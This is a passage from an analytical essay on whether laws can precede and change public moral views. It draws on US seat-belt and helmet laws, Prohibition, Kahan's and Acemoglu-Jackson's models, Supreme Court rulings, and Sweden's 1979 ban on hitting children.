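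The Act of 1838 put the duty on a few businesses and failed, so that was not enough by itself. The Act of 1852 added a permanent body of officials who could refuse a licence and tighten the rules as they learned. The drug law of 1906 gave its enforcers much weaker powers, and Congress had to keep returning to it. The laws of 1938 and 1966 let officials act without a new vote each time. In product liability, appeal courts likewise extended the rule from one case to the next. Legislators could therefore begin with requirements that offended hardly anyone, such as a padded dashboard, and leave the stricter ones for later.

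Officials who can revise rules can also relax them. In 1981 NHTSA cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and the Supreme Court had to make the agency reconsider in 1983.

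## When has law ahead of public morals failed or been reversed?

From 1968, federal rules required seat belts in new cars sold in the United States. Manufacturers fitted them, but most motorists didn't wear them. Requiring people to wear belts depended on a further moral premise, that the state may compel adults to protect themselves, and many Americans rejected it. The federal government first tried to compel belt use through a device in the car, but Congress abolished that requirement within fifteen months. The states tried again ten years later with small fines, and most of those laws lasted.

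### The ignition interlock

Advertising did little to increase seat belt use, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). In 1972 NHTSA began requiring new cars to have either automatic protection, such as airbags, or a buzzer and light that came on if someone in the front was unbelted. Nearly all manufacturers chose the buzzer and light. Drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it, and a study of privately owned cars found no significant effect on belt use.

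NHTSA then required every 1974 model to have an ignition interlock, which let the car start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or fastened the belt. The agency had paid for just one comparison beforehand, using rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars without a reminder and 56 per cent in cars with the interlock, but the interlock did not do significantly better than a buzzer. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own cars.

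The interlock worked at first. Observers at 138 sites found that 59 per cent of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28 per cent of drivers of 1973 models. A survey of 19 cities found 67 per cent for 1974 models. Belt use then fell as owners disconnected the device or found ways around it.

Congress ended the requirement in October 1974 with the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*. The Act barred any federal standard from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford urged every American to wear a seat belt but called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

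The same Act made manufacturers repair safety defects for free and ordered new standards for school buses. Congress was therefore still willing to impose new duties on car makers while removing one from motorists. A 1978 survey found that the public also preferred, by two to one, that the government require automatic protection in new cars rather than force people to wear belts, whether by a device or by a fine. As of late 2024, the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still barred federal standards from requiring an interlock.

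### Fines for not wearing a belt

Public opposition to fines was just as strong. In Gallup polls quoted by FEE, a free-market foundation that opposed belt laws, opposition to a $25 fine for not wearing a belt was 71 per cent in 1973, 78 per cent in 1977 and 75 per cent in June 1982. People could reject the law's moral premise while accepting the facts behind it, and few seem to have doubted that belts worked. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a study for the car industry, reported in 1985, in which 86 per cent of Americans believed that belts saved lives but only 41 per cent used them.

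New York's seat-belt law for adults, the first in the country, took effect on 1 December 1984. As with the Factory Acts, legislators had already dealt with the easier case of protecting children. CDC's *State Legislative Activities Concerning the Use of Seat Belts* (1985) records that all fifty states required restraints for small children. The National Motorists Association (1996), a drivers' lobby, complained that legislators had promised not to extend these laws to adults.

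Like the employers who backed workers' compensation, car makers had their own reason to support belt laws and did not need to accept the laws' moral premise. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 models, but said the government might drop the requirement if states containing two thirds of the population had passed belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers set up a lobbying organisation, Traffic Safety Now, to persuade states to pass them. The states missed the target, so the industry had to install the automatic systems anyway, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 per cent of the population.

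Massachusetts enacted a seat belt law in 1985, with a $15 fine. The radio host Jerry Williams led a campaign against it, and in November 1986 voters repealed it by 53 per cent to 47. *Repeal of the Massachusetts seat belt law* (Hingson, Levenson and colleagues, 1988) reports a survey of 1,046 adults in the summer before the vote, in which 61 per cent intended to vote for the law. When the researchers interviewed most of the same people again after the vote, 15 per cent of the law's supporters had switched sides, compared with 4 per cent of its opponents.

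Switching on that scale would have reduced support only to about 53 per cent. The survey had probably overestimated support from the start, because households that refused to take part were more likely to oppose the law. People who resent official interference may also resent questions about it, so any poll showing a narrow majority for a new duty may overstate support.

The law's supporters had evidence that it was working. Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts’s Seat Belt Law* cites a state-sponsored study that found 8 per cent fewer deaths and 23 per cent fewer serious injuries. But fewer than 40 per cent of residents were wearing belts, so the law probably did not cause all of the improvement.

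In early 1994, the Massachusetts legislature brought back the seat belt law with a $25 fine, overriding Governor William Weld's veto, Stein reported at the time in *Massachusetts Imposes $25 Fine on Drivers Who Fail to Buckle up*. The state held another referendum that November, and this time voters kept the law.

National opinion had changed before then. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), Gallup found in 1988 that 54 per cent favoured a $25 fine and 43 per cent opposed it. Support had therefore at least doubled in six years. Over the same period, the proportion who said they had worn a belt on their last trip rose from 17 to 69 per cent, so far fewer people would have risked the fine. Many people may have accepted the law because they already wore belts, without deciding that the state should protect adults from themselves.

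| Year | Wearing a belt | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 11% | Drivers, CDC |
| 1982 | 17% | Adults' own reports, Gallup |
| 1988 | 69% | Adults' own reports, Gallup |
| 1990 | 49% | Drivers, CDC |
| 2012 | 86.1% | Front-seat occupants observed by NHTSA |
| 2025 | 91.3% | Front-seat occupants observed by NHTSA |

The Gallup figure for 1988 is well above the CDC figure for 1990. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but some people had probably begun to say they regularly wore a seat belt when they did not. If so, they thought others expected them to wear one, which suggests that the perceived norm was changing faster than behaviour.

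Most states started with a weak law that relied on *secondary enforcement*, meaning the police could ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. Under *primary enforcement*, they could stop a car just because the driver was unbelted. In 2002 belt use was 80 per cent in states with primary enforcement and 69 per cent in the others, according to the Transportation Research Board. By 2025 the gap had shrunk to about three points, 91.9 per cent against 88.7, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). Many states moved to primary enforcement between those years, so the two groups did not contain the same states in 2025 as in 2002.

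Massachusetts never made that change. Insurance Journal (2016) traced its reluctance to the 1986 campaign. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Law Chart by State* (2024) puts belt use there at 77.0 per cent in 2022, barely above the 75.7 per cent in New Hampshire, which has no belt law for adults. Nebraska, whose voters also repealed a belt law in 1986, had 76.3 per cent. Secondary enforcement alone does not explain these figures, because Nevada has it too and reached 93.1 per cent. Repeal may have done lasting damage, or people in these states may always have been more hostile to belts. By 2025, belt use in Massachusetts had risen to a state record of 85.5 per cent, according to the Greenfield Recorder (2026).

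New Hampshire's figure is also a reason to give belt laws less credit, since about three quarters of its people wore belts without any threat of a fine. But they had grown up watching national advertising and driving through states that fined people for not wearing belts, so the figure cannot show what would have happened if no state had passed a law.

New York's law is still one of the clearest examples of a law that came before majority support and lasted. The polls were national, so New Yorkers may have been more in favour of the law than most Americans, but other states followed New York long before 1988.

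### National Prohibition

Prohibition had much more formal support than any seat belt law. In December 1917 the House of Representatives approved the Eighteenth Amendment by 282 to 128. Three quarters of the states had ratified it by January 1919, and all but two of the forty-eight eventually did. From January 1920 it banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drink, though not buying or drinking it.

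Those votes exaggerated how many people accepted the moral premise that it is wrong to sell a drink to a sober adult. State legislatures ratified the amendment, and many gave rural districts more than their share of seats. Ohio's voters narrowly rejected their legislature's ratification in November 1919, but the Supreme Court ruled the next year that their vote had no effect. The Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, supported any candidate who would vote for it, even if he drank. A determined minority could therefore decide close elections and win the votes of legislators who did not share its beliefs.

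Prohibition's supporters also had different reasons for backing it. Some thought drinking was a sin, while others wanted to close saloons, keep workers sober or save grain during the war. *Law, Psychology, and Morality* (Bilz and Nadler, 2009) cites the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's argument that the mainly rural, Protestant activists also meant to express contempt for how urban elites and Catholic immigrants lived.

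This coalition showed the weakness of incompletely theorised agreements when Congress had to define "intoxicating" liquor. The Volstead Act of 1919 set the limit at 0.5 per cent alcohol, which banned ordinary beer and wine. People who had only wanted to get rid of saloons and spirits found themselves supporting a much wider ban.

The federal government began enforcing Prohibition with about 1,500 agents and relied on the states for most of the work. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own in 1923. Liquor cases filled the federal courts, and some judges held "bargain days" when defendants pleaded guilty in return for small fines. In 1929, Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offence of selling liquor from six months to five years. The country repealed the Eighteenth Amendment in 1933. By then the Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue of a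 legal drinks industry very attractive, so moral disagreement was only one cause of the repeal.

In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated drinking from alcohol-related deaths, hospital admissions and arrests, because there are no sales records for illegal drink. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It did not rise sharply after repeal and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

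Both sides can use these estimates. Drinking did not surge when Prohibition ended in 1933, so the law may have had little effect on consumption by then. But Prohibition may also have broken many people's drinking habit, so that consumption recovered slowly after repeal. The Depression also left people with less money for alcohol, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

In *The Age of Reform* (1955), Richard Hofstadter treated Prohibition as a narrow rural crusade and a poor substitute for real reform. John Burnham objected in 1968 that Prohibition had substantially reduced drinking, especially among workers, and that its bad reputation owed much to hostile journalists. Jack Blocker made a similar case in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006). In *The War on Alcohol* (2016), Lisa McGirr challenged the idea that officials simply failed to enforce the law. She showed how harshly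 they enforced it against immigrants, black Americans and the poor.

These historians partly disagree about what should count as failure. Prohibition probably improved public health for some years, since people drank less, but it did not convince most Americans that selling alcohol was wrong, and it was repealed. It is stronger evidence than any of the safety laws that law needs shared morals. But its enforcers lacked money as well as public agreement, so the lack of agreement may not be the only reason it failed.

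### Kahan's sticky norms

The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed an explanation for failures of this kind in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000). He calls a norm *sticky* if its popularity makes officials reluctant to enforce a law meant to change it. Date rape is one of his main examples. His argument has five steps:

1. Police officers, prosecutors, jurors and judges want to do their duty, but they also dislike punishing people more severely than they think is deserved.
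2. If the law condemns the conduct only slightly more than they do, their sense of duty prevails and they enforce it.
3. Regular enforcement makes the conduct look more blameworthy. Public opinion moves towards the law, and so do the views of officials, who belong to the same public.
4. The legislature can then raise the penalty a little and repeat the process.
5. If the law condemns the conduct much more than officials do, they find reasons not to arrest, charge or convict. The public sees people break the law without consequences and concludes that the conduct is acceptable. This confirms the old norm and makes officials even more reluctant.

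This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Penalties and officials' views of what the conduct deserves are both measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Officials' views start evenly spread between 10 and 30, and each official will enforce a penalty up to 10 points above his own view. Every year, all of their views shift by 20 × (*s* − 0.5) points, where *s* is the share of officials who enforced the law, so views rise if more than half enforce it and fall if fewer do.

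| Law | Average view | Penalty | Officials who enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh start, year 1 | 20 | 60 | 0% |
| Harsh start, year 2, after a cut | 10 | 25 | 25% |
| Mild start, year 1 | 20 | 25 | 75% |
| Mild start, year 2 | 25 | 30 | 75% |
| Mild start, year 8 | 55 | 60 | 75% |

When the legislature raises the penalty by five points a year, it reaches 60 in the eighth year, and three quarters of officials enforce it. No official would have enforced a penalty of 60 in the first year. The harsh law also does lasting damage. A penalty of 25 would have worked at the start, but when the legislature retreats to it, only a quarter of officials enforce it because their views have fallen in the meantime.

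In this example, the outcome depends on whether the first penalty is above or below 30. At 28, officials' views rise by two points, and at 32 they fall by two. Real legislators do not know where that line is, and Kahan's theory includes no method for finding it.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson later reached a similar conclusion from a formal model in which citizens decide whether to report lawbreakers. Kahan's account also fits much of the history. Prohibition was a hard shove, and Congress made it harsher in 1929, when officials were already struggling to enforce it. Seat belt laws began as gentle nudges. The National Motorists Association, which opposes these laws, agrees that most legislatures responded to public resistance with small fines and secondary enforcement. Many states later tightened the rules. The magistrates who fined mill owners trivial sums were the kind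 of reluctant enforcers Kahan describes.

Kahan's theory does not explain every failure. It is about officials who can decline to enforce a law, but voters and legislators can repeal a law that officials are willing to enforce. Massachusetts voters repealed their law even though its penalty, a $15 fine, was gentle. An interlock leaves nothing for a police officer or juror to decide, so motorists complained to Congress or disconnected the wires.

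A weak law may also stay weak. Edwards argues that when a law is out of step with norms but goes unenforced, most people never feel its effects, so there is less pressure to change it. The mismatch can then last indefinitely, without the downward spiral that Kahan predicts or any progress towards a new norm. Edwards also warns that officials may enforce a widely ignored law mainly against minorities, as McGirr found they did under Prohibition.

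Starting with a mild law also raises a moral problem. A legislature that sets a low penalty for domestic violence, hoping to raise it later, gives today's victims less protection for the sake of future ones. That may be justified if a severe law would protect nobody because officials would refuse to apply it, but legislators would need good evidence of that.

Kahan's theory can become as circular as Sumner's, because a historian can call any law that succeeded a nudge and any that failed a shove. Researchers could avoid this by asking police officers, prosecutors and potential jurors, before a law takes effect, what they think the conduct deserves.

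### The selection problem

Whether a law that gets ahead of public morals seems to have failed can depend on when it is judged. Belt laws now seem to have been bound to succeed, but they did not seem so in October 1974, when Congress banned the interlock, or in November 1986, when Massachusetts voted for repeal. A historian writing in 1987 could have used them as proof that law cannot get ahead of public morals. Prohibition might have seemed a success in 1921, when drinking had fallen sharply.

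People also tend to forget proposals that never became law. *Paternalism in Historical Context* counts at least ten attempts to pass a seat-belt law in Britain between 1973 and 1981. Not wearing a belt became an offence there only in 1983. A list of British safety laws would leave out the attempts that failed.

Timing also biases the evidence, because legislators prefer to act when they expect the public to accept a law. Barbara Castle dropped random breath tests because she doubted the public would accept them, so nobody can know how they would have fared in 1967. Bilz and Nadler point out that it is hard to tell whether the Civil Rights Act of 1964 reduced discrimination at work or passed because attitudes were already changing. If legislators usually wait for opinion to start changing, even a complete list of enacted laws will make law look more powerful than it is.

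Bilz and Nadler also consider whether campaigners' behaviour is evidence that changing the law changes morals. Campaigners keep spending money and effort on it, so if they are rational, it presumably works often enough to be worthwhile. Bilz and Nadler recognise that this is weak evidence. Campaigners may be learning from the same incomplete list of cases as everyone else, in which the famous victories are easy to find.

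For generations, politicians have cited the failure of Prohibition as an argument against new laws, as Galbraith did in 1966, but few people remember that the Apprentices Act of 1802 went largely unenforced. The laws that come to mind first are therefore likely to be spectacular successes or failures, and a theory based on either group alone will be wrong about ordinary laws.

A better method is to choose laws by subject and date of enactment before looking at what became of them. By this method, adult seat belt laws have a good record. The CDC counted them in 41 states and the District of Columbia at the end of 1991, and only a few states had repealed one by then.

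*Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States* records that every state except California had a motorcycle-helmet law by 1975, because states without one risked losing federal road-safety money. Motorcyclists argued that the laws violated their liberty, and in December 1975 the Senate voted to end the financial penalty. About twenty states repealed or weakened their helmet laws over the next few years.

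Many states repealed helmet laws covering all riders even though almost all riders obeyed them, and kept seat belt laws that about half of people ignored. By CDC's figures, the helmet laws raised helmet use from 40–60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, while belt laws raised belt use only from 10–20 per cent to 40–60 per cent. A small group of motorcyclists cared a great deal about helmets, and once states no longer risked losing federal money, few legislators had a strong reason to resist them.

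## Can a law change what people think is right?

American motorcyclists obeyed helmet laws while campaigning against them, so people can obey a law for years without coming to agree with it. Other laws seem to have changed opinion as well as conduct. An *expressive effect* is a change in views or behaviour caused by what a law says rather than by its penalties. If these effects are large and reliable, a legislature could act before a moral consensus exists and expect the law to help produce one.

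Researchers have good evidence that laws and court rulings can change people's perceptions of social norms, sometimes within weeks. The evidence that laws and rulings change people's own moral views is weaker, and most of it comes from slow shifts in opinion that had several possible causes.

### How a law could change minds

One way a law can change moral views is by changing habits. *Law, Moral Attitudes, and Behavioral Change* (Bilz and Nadler, 2014) gives the example of recycling. If a law makes recycling convenient, more people do it, and some of them later come to think it wrong not to. Psychologists explain this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their conduct and beliefs do not match, which they can relieve by changing the belief. In a classic experiment, people who had to choose between two products they liked almost equally later rated the chosen one higher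 and the rejected one lower. But this works only if people feel that the choice was their own. Someone who recycles to avoid a heavy fine can explain his behaviour by the fine, so he has no need to change his beliefs. A severe penalty may therefore increase compliance but do less to change moral views.

A law can also draw attention to a risk. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a grave danger to health, and the next year Congress required warnings on cigarette packets. *Expressive law and social norms* (Nadler, 2024) describes how scientific evidence, public concern and regulation strengthened one another over the following decades. Drawing attention to a risk can change people's moral judgement of an act without changing the principle behind it. A person who always thought it wrong to endanger others may condemn smoking in a restaurant only after learning that the smoke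 is harmful.

People may also treat a law as evidence of what others approve of. If an elected legislature bans something, they may conclude that most of their neighbours disapprove of it, and then hide the conduct or give it up. The ban changes the perceived norm first, and may never change people's own views on whether the conduct is wrong.

Group identity usually weakens a law's effect on what people think is right. Bilz and Nadler report that about three quarters of Americans have supported limited gun control, such as registration, since the 1930s, while gun laws became stricter at some times and looser at others. In Virginia, pollsters found the same attitudes before a vote on gun reform and six months after it. Support was already too high for stricter laws to raise it much, but looser laws did not lower it either. Nadler argues that people resist a law when it threatens something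 their group identifies with, and that much of the opposition to gun laws and vaccine mandates arises this way.

Finally, a law can change the social meaning of an act. American courts began to treat sexual harassment at work as a form of discrimination, which gave a new name to behaviour that many had dismissed as flirtation and recognised that it had a victim. In 2012 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled against a dental hygienist whose employer had fired her because he found her attractive and his wife was jealous. The ruling followed settled law, but commentators across the country ridiculed it, and the right-leaning *Chicago Tribune* called the dentist "a creep and a boor". Bilz and Nadler consider this reaction a strong sign that anti-discrimination law had shaped public morals. The reaction shows how far opinion had moved. But the public was condemning something the law allowed, so people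 were not just repeating a legal rule, and women's growing place in the workforce could also have changed opinion.

All these routes except habit depend on people knowing what the law is, because a law cannot change people's views if they think it already matches those views. Nadler reports that most people do not know most rules of criminal law and assume that the law matches their own moral intuitions.

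### Attempted suicide and legal thresholds

Attempted suicide stopped being a crime in England and Wales in 1961. Opponents of such reforms often fear that the public will mistake repeal for approval. The criminologist Nigel Walker and the psychologist Michael Argyle tested this in *Does the Law Affect Moral Judgements?* (1964). They compared people who knew the law had changed with people who thought attempted suicide was still a crime, and found no significant difference between the two groups' moral judgements of it.

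This was evidence against a strong expressive effect, but knowledge of the repeal was not randomly assigned, and people who followed the news may have differed from the rest in education or religion. Walker and the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz addressed this problem with an experiment in *Laws and Moral Judgments* (1967). They told some students that certain acts were illegal and told others what their fellow students thought of the acts. Learning about the law moved the students' moral judgements slightly, but learning about their peers' opinions moved them more.

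Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger have since run a much larger series of experiments, with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, and concluded in *Law and Norms* (2023) that laws can cause norms to change. They studied acts that become illegal at an exact threshold. For example, selling beer to a customer a week before his eighteenth birthday is almost the same act as selling it to him a week after. If people judge the two sales very differently, the difference probably comes from the law. Participants read short descriptions of such acts and earned money for accurately judging how others would rate them, which gave them a reason to report the social norm rather than their own opinion.

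An earlier version of the study by Lane and Nosenzo, with about 800 participants, found that laws influenced norms "often, but not always", and that the effect was stronger in some situations than in others. The method can show that a legal line affects what people regard as socially acceptable, but not that anyone came to believe the premise behind it. Most participants may already have thought that children should not buy alcohol, in which case the law only set the age at which childhood ends. Similarly, people may already have thought that drunk driving was wrong, and the drink-drive limit of 80 milligrams only set how much alcohol was too much.

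### Two Supreme Court rulings

The United States Supreme Court ruled in June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied the ruling's effect in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). Before the ruling, they ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to the ABA Journal. Some participants read a fictitious expert opinion that the Court was very likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, while the others read that it was very unlikely to. Participants who read that a favourable ruling was very likely thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were also more supportive themselves.

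Tankard and Paluck then followed a different group of 1,063 people through the real ruling, questioning them five times between March and late July. After the decision, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but their own opinions did not change. A comparison using separate samples found the same pattern, and liberals and conservatives responded alike. Tankard's explanation, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, is that people's opinions are tied to their other views, such as their religion, and so are harder to change.

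The size of the change is less certain. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that the jump in perceived support for same-sex marriage was twice the rise in personal support over the previous fifteen years. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because Pew's polls show personal support rising by about twenty points between 2001 and 2015, so perceived support would have had to jump by forty points in a few weeks. The comparison may be with the average yearly rise instead.

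The 2015 study could not show what people were responding to. They may have trusted the Court to know which way the country was moving, or seen the street celebrations and wedding photographs. The Court's 2022 ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* gave researchers a way to separate these explanations, because it ended the constitutional right to abortion, which most Americans wanted to keep. If people learned the norm from the Court, they should have come to think fewer Americans supported legal abortion, but if they learned it from the public reaction, which included large protests, they should have come to think more did.

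Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, found that the perceived norm moved against the Court. They surveyed people before a draft of the ruling leaked in May 2022, after the leak, and after the final decision in June, using both a repeated group and separate samples. Between the second and third surveys, the proportion who thought Americans supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the repeated group and 2.0 in the separate samples. Personal support for legal abortion had risen by about six points in ten years, so the perceived norm moved roughly a third as much in under two months. The researchers first asked this question after the leak, so these figures exclude any change the leak itself caused.

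Personal moral opposition to abortion did not change in either dataset. Support for keeping abortion legal rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples but did not change significantly among the people who answered repeatedly.

The Court did persuade some people on narrower questions. After the leak, support for overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established the right, rose by 5.7 points among Republicans in the repeated group. *Dobbs* concerned a fifteen-week limit. After the ruling, people's average estimate of when a foetus could survive outside the womb fell from above fifteen weeks to below it. Doctors put viability at well over twenty weeks, so publicity about the case seems to have made people's factual beliefs less accurate.

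The ruling had its largest effect on how people viewed the Court. From before the leak to after the decision, the Court's perceived legitimacy fell by about eleven points among Democrats and rose by nearly eight among Republicans. The Court issued other divisive rulings in June, but more than half of the fall among Democrats came at the time of the leak, before which there had been no rulings of comparable prominence.

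Together, the two rulings suggest that people learn what others think mainly from the reaction to a law. If a legislature passes a law amid angry protests, people may therefore conclude that the public opposes it, even if a quiet majority supports it.

### Where bias fell and where it rose

Surveys taken within weeks of a ruling may miss slower changes in personal views. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) looked for such changes over a longer period. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so the researchers could compare trends in anti-gay bias before and after each state did so. They used the locations and test results of about a million people. The tests measured both the attitudes people reported and those the researchers inferred from how quickly people paired words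 and images.

Bias against gay people was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage. In states that legalised it before the Supreme Court ruled, bias then fell about twice as fast, according to Inverse. In the fifteen states that had not, bias had also been falling, but it rose after the ruling. The researchers checked their first survey against a second one of 10,870 people.

The study measured personal attitudes and found a change where Tankard and Paluck had found none. The longer period may explain the difference, since people had time to meet married couples or hear that friends had changed their minds. The samples may also explain it. The researchers compared different people at different times, and visitors to a website who choose to take a test of bias are not typical Americans.

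It is also unclear how much of the change the laws caused. A state is likely to legalise same-sex marriage when its residents' attitudes are changing quickly, so whatever led to the law may also have caused the rapid fall in bias after it. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told McGill University (2019) that the team had some evidence of a causal effect but it might go in both directions. He suggested that bias rose in the fifteen states because support there had not yet reached a tipping point.

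This fits the idea that people resent a moral change imposed from outside, but judges had ordered same-sex marriage in many of the other states too, without a vote by the legislature or the public. The fifteen states were also more conservative, which could explain the increase without any special resentment of the Supreme Court.

Not every study finds a backlash. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) summarises a comparison of surveys from before and after marriage equality, which found no large or lasting negative reaction among the general public. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a research review, concluded that legal marriage generally went with greater public support for the rights of sexual minorities. Hehman himself suspected that the increase had since levelled off or reversed. Any backlash was probably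 local and temporary, though even a temporary backlash can last long enough for opponents to repeal a law.

### Who reports lawbreakers?

A law can also change norms by changing what people do and expect others to do, even if its message persuades nobody. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models this. Governments can't watch everyone, so enforcement depends partly on people reporting one another. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in 2014 that 42.2 per cent of frauds first came to light through a tip, compared with 2.2 per cent through the police and other enforcement agencies.

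In the model, each person chooses a level of some harmful behaviour, such as evading tax or cutting corners on safety. The person then meets a partner. Leaving aside fines and the harm done by other people's behaviour, the payoff is

−*a*(*B* − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)(*B* − *B*ₚ)²

where *B* is the person's behaviour, *θ* is the level he would prefer, and *B*ₚ is his partner's behaviour. The first term is the cost of departing from his own preference, and the second is the cost of not matching his partner. The smaller *a* is, the more he cares about matching. If there is no law, people choose a mixture of their own preference and the average one.

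Suppose a law sets a maximum level for some behavior, and anyone caught exceeding it must pay a fine and cut back to the limit. Someone who has obeyed the law can report a partner who has not, but a lawbreaker can't, because an investigation would expose him as well. An offender is certain to meet someone willing to report him if everyone else obeys, but he will probably meet someone who has to keep quiet if most people break the law. The same law and fine can therefore lead to either full obedience or widespread lawbreaking, depending on what people expect of each other.

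A hypothetical industry can show why the size of a legal change matters. Each firm chooses a level of risk from 0 to 100 and cares only about matching its partners. When two partners choose different levels, each loses the square of the difference. Established firms all operate at 50, and each new firm works with an established one. Inspectors catch one offender in ten, fine it 1,000 and force it down to the legal maximum. Established firms are allowed to follow the law that applied when they started.

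Suppose that the government lowers the maximum from 50 to 20 at once. A new firm that obeys will be 30 points away from its partner, at a cost of 900. If it stays at 50, its partner will not report it, because a report would force the new firm down to 20 and leave the partner with the same mismatch. The new firm then risks only inspection, so it breaks the law, because the expected cost of doing so is a tenth of (900 + 1,000), or 190, compared with 900 for obeying.

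If the government instead lowers the maximum by ten points for each generation of firms, the calculation changes.

| Change in the maximum | Partner's level | Cost of obeying | Expected cost of breaking | What new firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 20 at once | 50 | 900 | 190 | Stay at 50 |
| 50 to 40 | 50 | 100 | 110 | Move to 40 |
| 40 to 30 | 40 | 100 | 110 | Move to 30 |
| 30 to 20 | 30 | 100 | 110 | Move to 20 |

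With these numbers, new firms obey any step smaller than about 10.5 points. Inspections are enough to get firms to take each small step, and reporting then keeps them at the new level. Once every firm is at 20, a newcomer operating at 50 would cause its partner a loss of 900, which the partner could remove by reporting the newcomer. After the sudden change, by contrast, the new firms at 50 are all breaking the law, so they can't report the next generation.

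In the full model, people have different preferences. After a sudden change in the law, everyone in the first generation breaks it, but people who prefer low levels of the restricted behavior later begin to obey and to report others. Some lawbreaking persists, whereas a gradual change can achieve full compliance. Acemoglu and Jackson prove these results only for cases where official enforcement is weak and people care a great deal about matching their partners' behavior. In a shorter account of the work, they give the example of smoking bans, which began in public places such as restaurants and cinemas and later covered shared and private offices.

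The conclusion resembles Kahan's advice about sticky norms, but the danger is different. Kahan's officials refuse to enforce a law whose punishment seems too severe, whereas the danger in Acemoglu and Jackson's model is a legal maximum set too far below current behaviour. In their model, higher fines reduce the number of lawbreakers, although those who remain break the law by more, and a high enough fine makes everyone obey. But the model assumes that partners do not mind how heavily the government punishes the people they report. If they did mind, as Kahan's officials do, a heavier fine could reduce reporting.

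The case for a less strict law also has an important exception. If a partner's behaviour does enough direct harm, people will obey a strict law so that they can report him, and making the law stricter increases obedience. Enforcement is harder where lawbreakers can choose each other as partners, as smugglers do.

Acemoglu and Jackson use "norm" to mean the behaviour people expect, not what they think is right. Firms at the end of the gradual route might all operate at 20 and still think the law foolish. Their model therefore explains how a law could become secure before anyone accepts its moral premise. People might later come to accept that premise out of habit, but the model does not include that step.

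### Sweden's ban on hitting children

Sweden's parliament voted 259 to 6 in March 1979 to forbid parents to hit their children. No other country had done this. The ban had no penalties of its own, although violence that amounted to assault was still a crime. The government sent a pamphlet to every household with children and used milk cartons to explain the ban, and within two years more than nine in ten families knew about it. If a law can change moral views just by what it says, this ban should have changed them.

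The psychologist Joan Durrant collected the polls in *Evaluating the Success of Sweden's Corporal Punishment Ban* (1999). The proportion of Swedes who thought children sometimes needed physical punishment was 53 per cent in 1965, 35 per cent in 1971, 26 per cent in 1981 and 11 per cent in 1994. So approval had fallen a long way before the ban. The table shows how fast it fell in each period.

| Period | Approval at start and end | Points lost per year | Share of remaining supporters lost per year |
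|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–71 | 53% to 35% | 3.0 | 7% |
| 1971–81 | 35% to 26% | 0.9 | 3% |
| 1981–94 | 26% to 11% | 1.2 | 6% |

The criminologist Julian Roberts argued in *Changing Public Attitudes towards Corporal Punishment* (2000) that these figures do not support the claim that the ban changed opinion, because the decline began long before it. The steepest fall was in the 1960s. A defender of the ban could reply that approval fell faster after 1981 than in the decade before, especially as a share of the people who still approved. But that comparison depends on four polls, and the 1994 survey was worded differently from the earlier ones. A change of a few points in any of them would alter the result.

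The 1979 ban was also the last of three legal changes. In 1957 parliament removed a provision of the criminal code that excused parents who caused minor injuries while punishing a child. In 1966 it removed the remaining permission to hit children from family law. Approval fell most steeply around and after this second change. The earlier reforms may therefore have contributed to the decline before 1979, and Roberts's objection may apply only to the final step. It is equally possible that falling approval led to all three reforms.

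Comparisons with other countries help only a little. The criminologist Kai Bussmann and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 parents in five European countries in 2007 and found that Swedish parents hit their children least. But Sweden was the first to ban hitting children partly because its people had turned against it early.

On the three-date test, the ban came after majority support, since most Swedes had rejected physical punishment by 1971. The 1966 repeal is a better candidate for a law that came first, because the poll from the year before still showed a small majority in favour of hitting. But the repeal only withdrew a permission, and few parents may have noticed it. Sweden's experience therefore suggests that a law can help complete a moral change, but it is much weaker evidence that a law can start one.

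### Do unjust laws weaken other laws?

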